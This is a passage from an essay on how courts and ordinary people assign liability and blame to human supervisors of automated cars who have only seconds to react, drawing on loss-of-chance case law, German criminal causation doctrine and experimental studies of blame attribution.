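With 8 seconds, the van's driver would recover only 7% of his loss under the formula, because it does not account for the crash having happened. Yet usually only people who suffered the harm sue. In the court's example, 85 of 100 such patients die, and proper care would have saved 30 of those 85, or 35%, which would justify an award of about $212,000. The two methods produce the same award if the negligence leaves the patient no chance of survival, as the jury in Matsuyama's case seems to have assumed. They would also produce the same total payments if patients who survived could claim for the risk they had run. The court left open whether anyone can claim before the harm occurs.

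Massachusetts juries should rarely face a case like the one with 8 seconds. Under *Loss of Chance*, the state's model jury instructions, jurors consider the lost chance only after deciding that the negligence did not cause the death. If the same instructions applied to supervisors, the woman would pay full damages with 4 or 8 seconds and 24% of them with 2.

### Why the House of Lords refused

In *Gregg v Scott*, a doctor negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused, by three votes to two, to award damages for the lost chance. Baroness Hale, in the majority, thought it unfair to defendants if claimants could get full damages when negligence probably caused the harm and partial damages when it only reduced their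 chances. She described this as "heads you lose everything, tails I win something". Lord Nicholls, in the minority, objected that losing a 45% chance of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% chance.

Lord Hoffmann argued that the course of the disease had definite causes and was not random, even if medical science could not identify those causes, and that courts deal with ignorance by deciding who has to prove what. He relied on an earlier case about a boy who had injured his hip falling out of a tree. A hospital failed to diagnose the fracture for five days, and the trial judge found a 25% chance that enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint. The House of Lords awarded nothing for that chance, because either enough vessels had survived or they had not.

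A supervisor's reaction time also has causes, and a recording of it can sometimes show whether watching would have been enough. Lord Hoffmann's argument is a good reason to look for such evidence before relying on group statistics, but a less convincing reason to award nothing when the evidence is insufficient, because somebody still has to bear the loss. In the hip case, as he acknowledged, the hospital's failure to examine the boy was the reason nobody knew how many blood vessels had survived. Similarly, when a supervisor looks away, nobody can observe how quickly she would have reacted if she had been watching.

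Baroness Hale's main objection was that full compensation for probable causes cannot sensibly coexist with partial awards for lost chances. If a leg is worth £100,000 and a careful doctor would have had a 90% chance of saving it, the patient now receives the full sum. Under a consistently proportional rule, he would receive £90,000, and a patient with a 20% chance would receive £20,000. Many people with good claims would therefore receive less, and trials would need more complicated expert evidence. These are serious drawbacks, but they count against partial awards in general only if precise percentages are hard to establish or full compensation for probable causes is worth preserving.

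Gregg's case was also an awkward one for changing the law because he was still alive. Lord Phillips noted that Gregg's prospects now seemed good and that the delay had probably made his cure more painful but had not prevented it. He thought there might be an argument for proportional damages where the bad outcome had already occurred, as it has for the van's driver.

### Beyond medicine

In *Matsuyama*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court counted at least 20 other states and the District of Columbia whose highest courts had accepted some version of the rule, and ten states whose courts had rejected it. Michigan's highest court accepted it, but the legislature then barred patients from recovering for a lost chance unless the chance had been above 50%. The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical negligence.

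The judges' reasons apply only partly to supervisors. One was that medicine more often has reliable evidence about chances. Survival rates by stage of cancer are well established, whereas measured takeover times differ greatly between studies. Another was that doctors undertake to give their patients the best possible chance. The woman in the car accepted the task of watching, but she promised the van's driver nothing. A professional who supervises cars for a company is more like a doctor, because she is paid to protect people from the cars' failures. The judges also wanted to avoid leaving the loss with the person least able to prevent it. That reason applies fully to the van's driver, who could do nothing about the woman's attention.

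English courts award damages for some lost chances outside medicine. Lord Nicholls cites a woman who lost the chance to compete in a beauty contest, and a client who lost the chance to sue because his solicitor missed a deadline. According to Lord Hoffmann, much depends on whose hypothetical conduct is uncertain. A court decides what the claimant or defendant would probably have done, but the claimant may recover for a lost chance that depended on what a third party would have done. He adds that this distinction rests on policy and that most of the successful claims concerned money.

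The distinction could matter for automated cars. If the van's driver sues the supervisor, the uncertainty is about what she herself would have done if she had been watching, so the more-likely-than-not rule applies. If he sues the manufacturer for giving her too little time, the uncertainty is about a third party's reaction, and he could argue for damages based on the chance that she would have braked. A court might well refuse, because the House of Lords in *Gregg* was unwilling to extend such awards to physical injuries like his. It would also be odd if the same probability led to partial damages from the manufacturer but none from the supervisor.

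### The lorry driver and the cyclist

German criminal courts require much stronger proof that proper conduct would have prevented the harm. In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice considered a lorry driver who had overtaken a cyclist with a gap of about 75 centimetres, when he should have left at least a metre. The cyclist, who was very drunk, fell under the trailer and died. There was a high probability that he would have swerved and died even if the driver had left enough room. The court held that the driver was not guilty of negligent killing, because a breach of the traffic rules counts as the cause of a death only if it is certain that proper driving would have prevented the death. A doubt about this is enough to acquit if it is based on the facts of the case and is not merely theoretical.

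If the same standard applied to the woman in the car and she had 2 or 4 seconds to react, the statistics alone would not be enough to convict her of negligently injuring the van's driver. Even with 8 seconds, 12 in 100 such crashes would have happened anyway, which is probably too much doubt for a conviction, though German courts do not express near-certainty as a percentage.

The criminal law scholar Claus Roxin proposed a different test in 1962. The law permits the risk that remains when a lorry overtakes at a proper distance, because traffic would otherwise be impossible. A driver who overtakes too closely exceeds that risk. If he increased the danger and the danger led to a death, Roxin held him responsible, even if the cyclist might have died anyway. On this view, the woman in the car is guilty in the 2-, 4- and 8-second cases, since looking away greatly increases the risk in each.

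Critics object that Roxin's approach lets courts convict people despite doubt. With 2 seconds to react, 73 of every 100 supervisors convicted for looking away would have crashed even if they had been watching. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts in favour of the accused, and the critics say that Roxin turns the crime of causing an injury into the crime of creating a danger. His supporters reply that there is no doubt about the fact the prosecution must prove, which is that the driver increased the risk. If that is uncertain, the driver must be acquitted.

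This reply succeeds only if increasing the risk is the right thing to prove. If the offence is meant to punish people for injuries their misconduct caused, Roxin's test leaves out the connection between the misconduct and the injury. A legislature that wants to punish supervisors for looking away can make that an offence in itself, with a penalty that does not depend on whether a crash follows. The lost chance would then be relevant to how serious the offence was, without having to serve as proof of who caused the injury.

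The dispute is harder for omissions. The lorry certainly ran over the cyclist, so the only question was whether leaving enough space would have made a difference. But a supervisor's failure to brake is connected to the injury only by what braking would have achieved. German courts therefore require that the omitted act would almost certainly have prevented the harm. Some scholars who accept Roxin's theory for actions reject it for omissions, because without that near-certainty there may be no causal connection.

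Others extend the theory and convict if acting would have reduced the risk. They can point out that the lorry driver's fault was also an omission, since he failed to leave more space. The distinction between act and omission is especially unstable for a supervisor, who may have switched on the automated system herself. It would be strange if one court convicted her because it focused on her switching the system on and then looking away, while another acquitted her because it focused on her failure to brake.

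### What each rule encourages

Civil liability also affects how much care people take. In a 1985 article on uncertain causation, the economist Steven Shavell found that a threshold probability for liability gives people too little reason to be careful if the probability that they caused a harm is usually below it, and can give them too much if it is usually above it. Making liability proportional to that probability avoids both problems, because over many cases people pay for as much harm as they cause.

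The next table applies this to 100 failures with a supervisor who looks away. It lists how many crashes her total payments would cover in full if every crash costs the same.

| Available time | Crashes caused by looking away | More likely than not | *Matsuyama* formula | Attributable fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 24 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 4 s | 33 | 50 | 16 | 33 |
| 8 s | 7 | 8 | 0.6 | 7 |

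Only payments in proportion to the attributable fraction match the harm in every row. But a supervisor usually does not know how much time she will have. If the three windows are equally common, looking away causes 64 crashes in 300 failures, and under the more-likely-than-not rule she pays for 58. The errors nearly cancel, so a proportional rule would hardly change her incentives. Overpaying when the window is 4 seconds is also less harmful than it looks, because she can avoid all liability by watching.

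Baroness Hale doubted that doctors need such incentives, because professional duty and concern for their patients are their main motives. The woman in the car has an additional motive, because a crash could injure her too. A remote supervisor is not in that danger, so liability may matter more as an incentive for her, unless insurance or her employer pays the damages.

The case for proportional liability is stronger for manufacturers, who can predict how much time their cars will give a supervisor to react. If a manufacturer could cheaply have given an attentive supervisor 2.5 seconds instead of 2, reducing crashes from 67 to 50 per 100 failures, the better design would have prevented about a quarter of the crashes. If courts found the cheaper design negligent but required proof that it more likely than not caused the particular crash, the manufacturer would win every case decided on these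 statistics, however many cars it sold. Under proportional liability, it would pay for the 17 additional crashes.

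## How people assign blame when a supervisor had little time

Courts have rules for cases where a supervisor had only some chance of reacting in time. Most people who hear about a crash don't know those rules or what the chance was, but their opinions matter because some of them serve on juries and all of them can pressure legislators. Researchers usually study these opinions by describing an invented crash and asking people how responsible each party was.

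### Drivers who must take over at once

Beckers and colleagues recruited 250 people with driving licences online and gave each of them one of five stories. (Twelve failed attention checks, and the median age of the rest was 25.) In every story, a driver called Robyn supervises a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then meets a situation it does not recognise and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. The stories differ only in what Robyn was doing beforehand:

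- watching the car and the road
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds
- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about a holiday (the researchers count this as a long distraction, although the published description says "a few seconds")

On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control and deal with it. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident.

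Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to intervene. The published regression coefficients imply average awareness ratings of about 81 for the attentive driver, 38 after a short distraction and 31 after a long one. Participants rated distracted drivers' ability to take control about 35 points lower than the attentive driver's.

But these ratings of ability had almost no effect on ratings of responsibility. Other things being equal, a driver rated 35 points less able was rated only about 2 points less responsible, and the data are compatible with no effect. The upper end of the 99% confidence interval is a difference of only about 8 points.

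Participants held Robyn, the driver, far more responsible than anyone else. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points lower than her and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. They rated distracted drivers about 15 points higher than the attentive driver, who still got roughly 70. The length of the distraction made no significant difference. Nor did it matter significantly whether the driver had chosen the distraction, such as by looking for a podcast, or her thoughts had simply drifted to dinner.

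### The culpability gap

Beckers and colleagues say that these judgments fall into a "culpability gap", Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's term for cases where people do not distribute responsibility reasonably among the humans involved. Here the driver gets most of the blame, although supervising an automated car has made her less able to avoid the crash. The paper's standard, taken from Flemisch and colleagues, is that a driver's responsibility should be no greater than her ability to control the outcome.

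Capping a supervisor's responsibility at her actual ability to react in time gives odd results in the running case. With 2 seconds available, the attentive supervisor could be at most 33% responsible and the one who looks away at most 8%, so a supervisor could reduce her blame by looking away. A better cap would be the ability she would have had if she had been watching. Participants who refused to excuse the driver with the podcast were therefore not obviously making a mistake.

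The attentive driver is better evidence of a gap. She lost no chance of preventing the crash, yet participants still gave her a rating of about 70. The driver who was thinking about dinner is also a reasonable example, since her mind wandered for only a few seconds and not by choice.

The researchers deliberately asked a broad question, "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?", so that participants could have any kind of responsibility in mind. Someone who answered 70 for the driver may have meant that taking over was her job, without thinking she deserved much blame.

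### When the driver and the car both fail

An earlier set of experiments helps to put the 70 in context. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars with two drivers, a main driver and a second one who monitors the first and corrects mistakes. The main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the second does not intervene. In the first study, 786 Americans rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were similar, so the researchers combined them:

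| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The third row is like the running case. The human supervisor gets more blame than the machine, but no more than she would if she were supervising another human. The difference arises because people blame the machine less when its supervisor is a human (57) than when its supervisor is another machine (68).

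This leniency disappeared when only one driver made a mistake. If the second driver swerved needlessly into a pedestrian, participants blamed a machine about as much as a human. They also thought the humans and machines in these cars were equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's abilities cannot explain why they blamed it less when both drivers made mistakes.

Awad and colleagues also asked about a fully autonomous car that failed to avoid a pedestrian. The person in that car had no part in the driving but still got an average rating of 33. The baseline on these scales is evidently above zero, so the attentive driver's 70 is less extreme than it looks.

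These experiments are weak evidence about how people judge slow reactions because, as Beckers and colleagues point out, the stories describe a driver who decided not to intervene. A supervisor who runs out of time has made no such decision. Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers when driver and car both fail, and they suggest that safety regulation may be needed to compensate. Their worry is reasonable, but unlike the participants, a jury can hear an expert explain how often attentive drivers react too late.

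### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

People who have used a system themselves seem to judge their own contribution better. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their model, which measures a person's share of responsibility by how much of the outcome the automation leaves unpredictable. Sixty students played factory inspectors and decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. An automated system showed its own verdict as a red or green square.

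The researchers made the task easy for half of the students and hard for the others. Each student made 100 decisions with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one. The table compares the share of responsibility that the model calculates for a perfectly rational user, the share measured from the students' choices, and how much the students felt they had contributed.

| Student | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
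| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |

All three columns put the four combinations in the same order. The model was badly wrong only about the less accurate students with the accurate system. These students should have followed the system's advice almost every time, but they often overruled it. They would have made better decisions if they had ignored the rectangles. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's.

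How responsible the students felt also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. They rated another person's responsibility in a similar way, giving higher ratings when that person used the less accurate system.

It is unclear how far this applies to supervisors with a deadline. The students saw each rectangle for 30 seconds and found out after every decision whether they had been right. A driver may go years without a serious failure, so she has little chance to learn how often she would react too late.

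### Feeling responsible at the wheel

How responsible drivers feel is harder to predict from what they do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people drove a simulated car that partly steered itself along a country road. In each of eight trials, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision. Afterwards, the drivers rated how responsible they had felt for the driving task.

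The researchers found no evidence that drivers felt more responsible the more often they took over or the further they moved the car from its planned path, though they had expected both. Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In the trials where driver and car steered together, slower drivers may also have felt more responsible, but this result came from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons.

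One possible explanation is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which the driver notices more. If this is right, a supervisor who barely avoids a crash may feel more responsible than one who corrects the car early, even though the second did the job better. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because they had few participants, who came from similar backgrounds. Still, the results are a reason not to use a supervisor's own sense of responsibility as evidence of how much chance she had to react.

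### Whether another decision would have helped

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested whether people consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently, as the formal measures do. They showed 50 participants animations of 16 commutes in which a woman called Jane and an AI could share the driving. At some point the AI asked Jane whether they should swap, and she decided. Jane and the AI always arrived late.

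The commutes came in pairs. The same things happened in both commutes of a pair, but the opposite decision would have got Jane to work on time in only one. Participants held her about 6 points more responsible, out of 100, in that commute. The evidence for this effect is weak, as the 95% interval runs from −1 to 14. Participants also held her more responsible if her decision was bad given what she knew at the time.

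One model combined how likely the opposite decision was to succeed with how much one would have expected Jane to make it. This model predicted her average ratings well (correlation 0.83), and much better than the time she had spent driving did (0.38). For the AI, driving time alone was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96.

This gives the formal measures some support. The chance that another decision would have succeeded, given what happened, resembles the attributable fraction, and the quality of the decision when Jane made it resembles the lost chance. People seem to give both some weight when they judge a human, but they differ a lot. Driving time fitted the ratings of 21 of the 50 participants better than any other model, including the one that did best overall.

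### Working with an AI

People can hold someone more responsible for a mistake when that person works with an AI rather than another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI or a human colleague. The team makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and it is unclear who is at fault. Participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the colleague was an AI.

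They did this even when they imagined being the employee. In the fourth study, the AI colleague raised the rating from 45 to 56 for participants who imagined themselves in the job and from 55 to 64 for those judging someone else. The researchers attribute this to an AI seeming less autonomous than a person, which makes the human appear to be the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. They did not preregister the studies, and a loan officer has much more time to think than a driver.

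Awad and colleagues found no such increase for human drivers, who were rated about the same whether they were supervising a machine or a person. The results may differ because both drivers in those stories had clearly failed, whereas participants in the bank studies had to guess who was at fault.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the two swapped roles and performed the same action. They also saw the AI's developer as an important cause, which reduced how much they attributed to the human user. People may therefore blame a supervisor less if they are reminded that somebody designed the system.

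### A neglected limit or an accepted duty

One explanation for the attentive driver's high rating is that people neglect the limits of human reaction times. Only a few participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues mentioned that drivers are easily distracted or react slowly, and those who did held the driver less responsible. Most participants had little experience to draw on, since 201 of the 250 had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car.

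Another explanation is that people know about these limits and are judging whether the driver fulfilled a duty. Most participants argued that a driver is supposed to supervise, that she chose to use the car, or that she should have known from the manual what it required. Meier, Wylie and Laham also found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether the culprit was human or a machine. In their third study, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less. Beckers and colleagues found no such shift to the manufacturer, perhaps because its conduct was the same in all five stories.

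There is also evidence that a supervisor's role affects how much blame they receive. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. But someone who supervises an AI closely usually has both a stronger duty to stop it and a better chance of succeeding, so this result doesn't show whether participants were responding to the duty or the chance.

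Duty doesn't easily explain why people blame the attentive driver, because she was supervising as she should. The explanation works only if her duty was to take over successfully, not just to watch. That is a very strict duty for someone with 2 seconds to react, and people might not impose it if they knew that two thirds of attentive drivers would fail. Both explanations could then be partly true, because people may be judging her by a duty that they impose only because they misjudge reaction times.

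### An experiment that would separate them

To find out, researchers could describe the same supervisor with the same duties and vary her stated chance of preventing the crash. One group would read that 33 in 100 attentive drivers react in time, another would read that 99 in 100 do, and a third would get no figure. The supervisor would be watching the road in half of the stories and looking away in the rest. The theories make different predictions, shown here with the running case's figures for 2 and 8 seconds.

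| What blame follows | Watching, 2 s to 8 s | Looking away, 2 s to 8 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A duty to prevent the crash | High throughout | High throughout |
| A duty to watch | Low throughout | High throughout |
| The lost chance | Zero throughout | Falls from 0.24 to 0.07 |
| The attributable fraction | Zero throughout | Rises from 0.27 to 0.88 |
| Her ability at the time | Rises from 0.33 to 0.99 | Rises from 0.08 to 0.92 |

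If people neglect reaction times, those who read the figure of 33 in 100 should blame the attentive supervisor less than those who get no figure. If they are instead holding the supervisor to a duty to prevent the crash, the figure should make little difference. A second experiment could fix the chance at 33 in 100 and vary the role, for example by comparing a paid supervisor with a passenger who can reach the brake. Participants in both experiments should answer separate questions about blame, causation and who ought to pay, so that it is clear what a high rating means.

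Detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take about 100 people per group, if ratings vary about as much as in the bank studies, where the standard deviation was around 25 points. That is twice as many people as read each story about Robyn.

None of the experiments described here told participants how likely the supervisor was to prevent the outcome and varied that probability while keeping the supervisor's role the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues came closest, but their participants had to work out for themselves whether another decision would have succeeded, and Jane never had to react to an emergency. Beckers and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would judge differently if they were told how automation affects drivers.

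It would also be useful to ask supervisors how they judge their own responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, used pairs of participants to compare the judgments of people working with an automated system with those of people observing them. Adding a real deadline to this design could show whether supervisors who have just reacted too late judge themselves as strictly as onlookers do.
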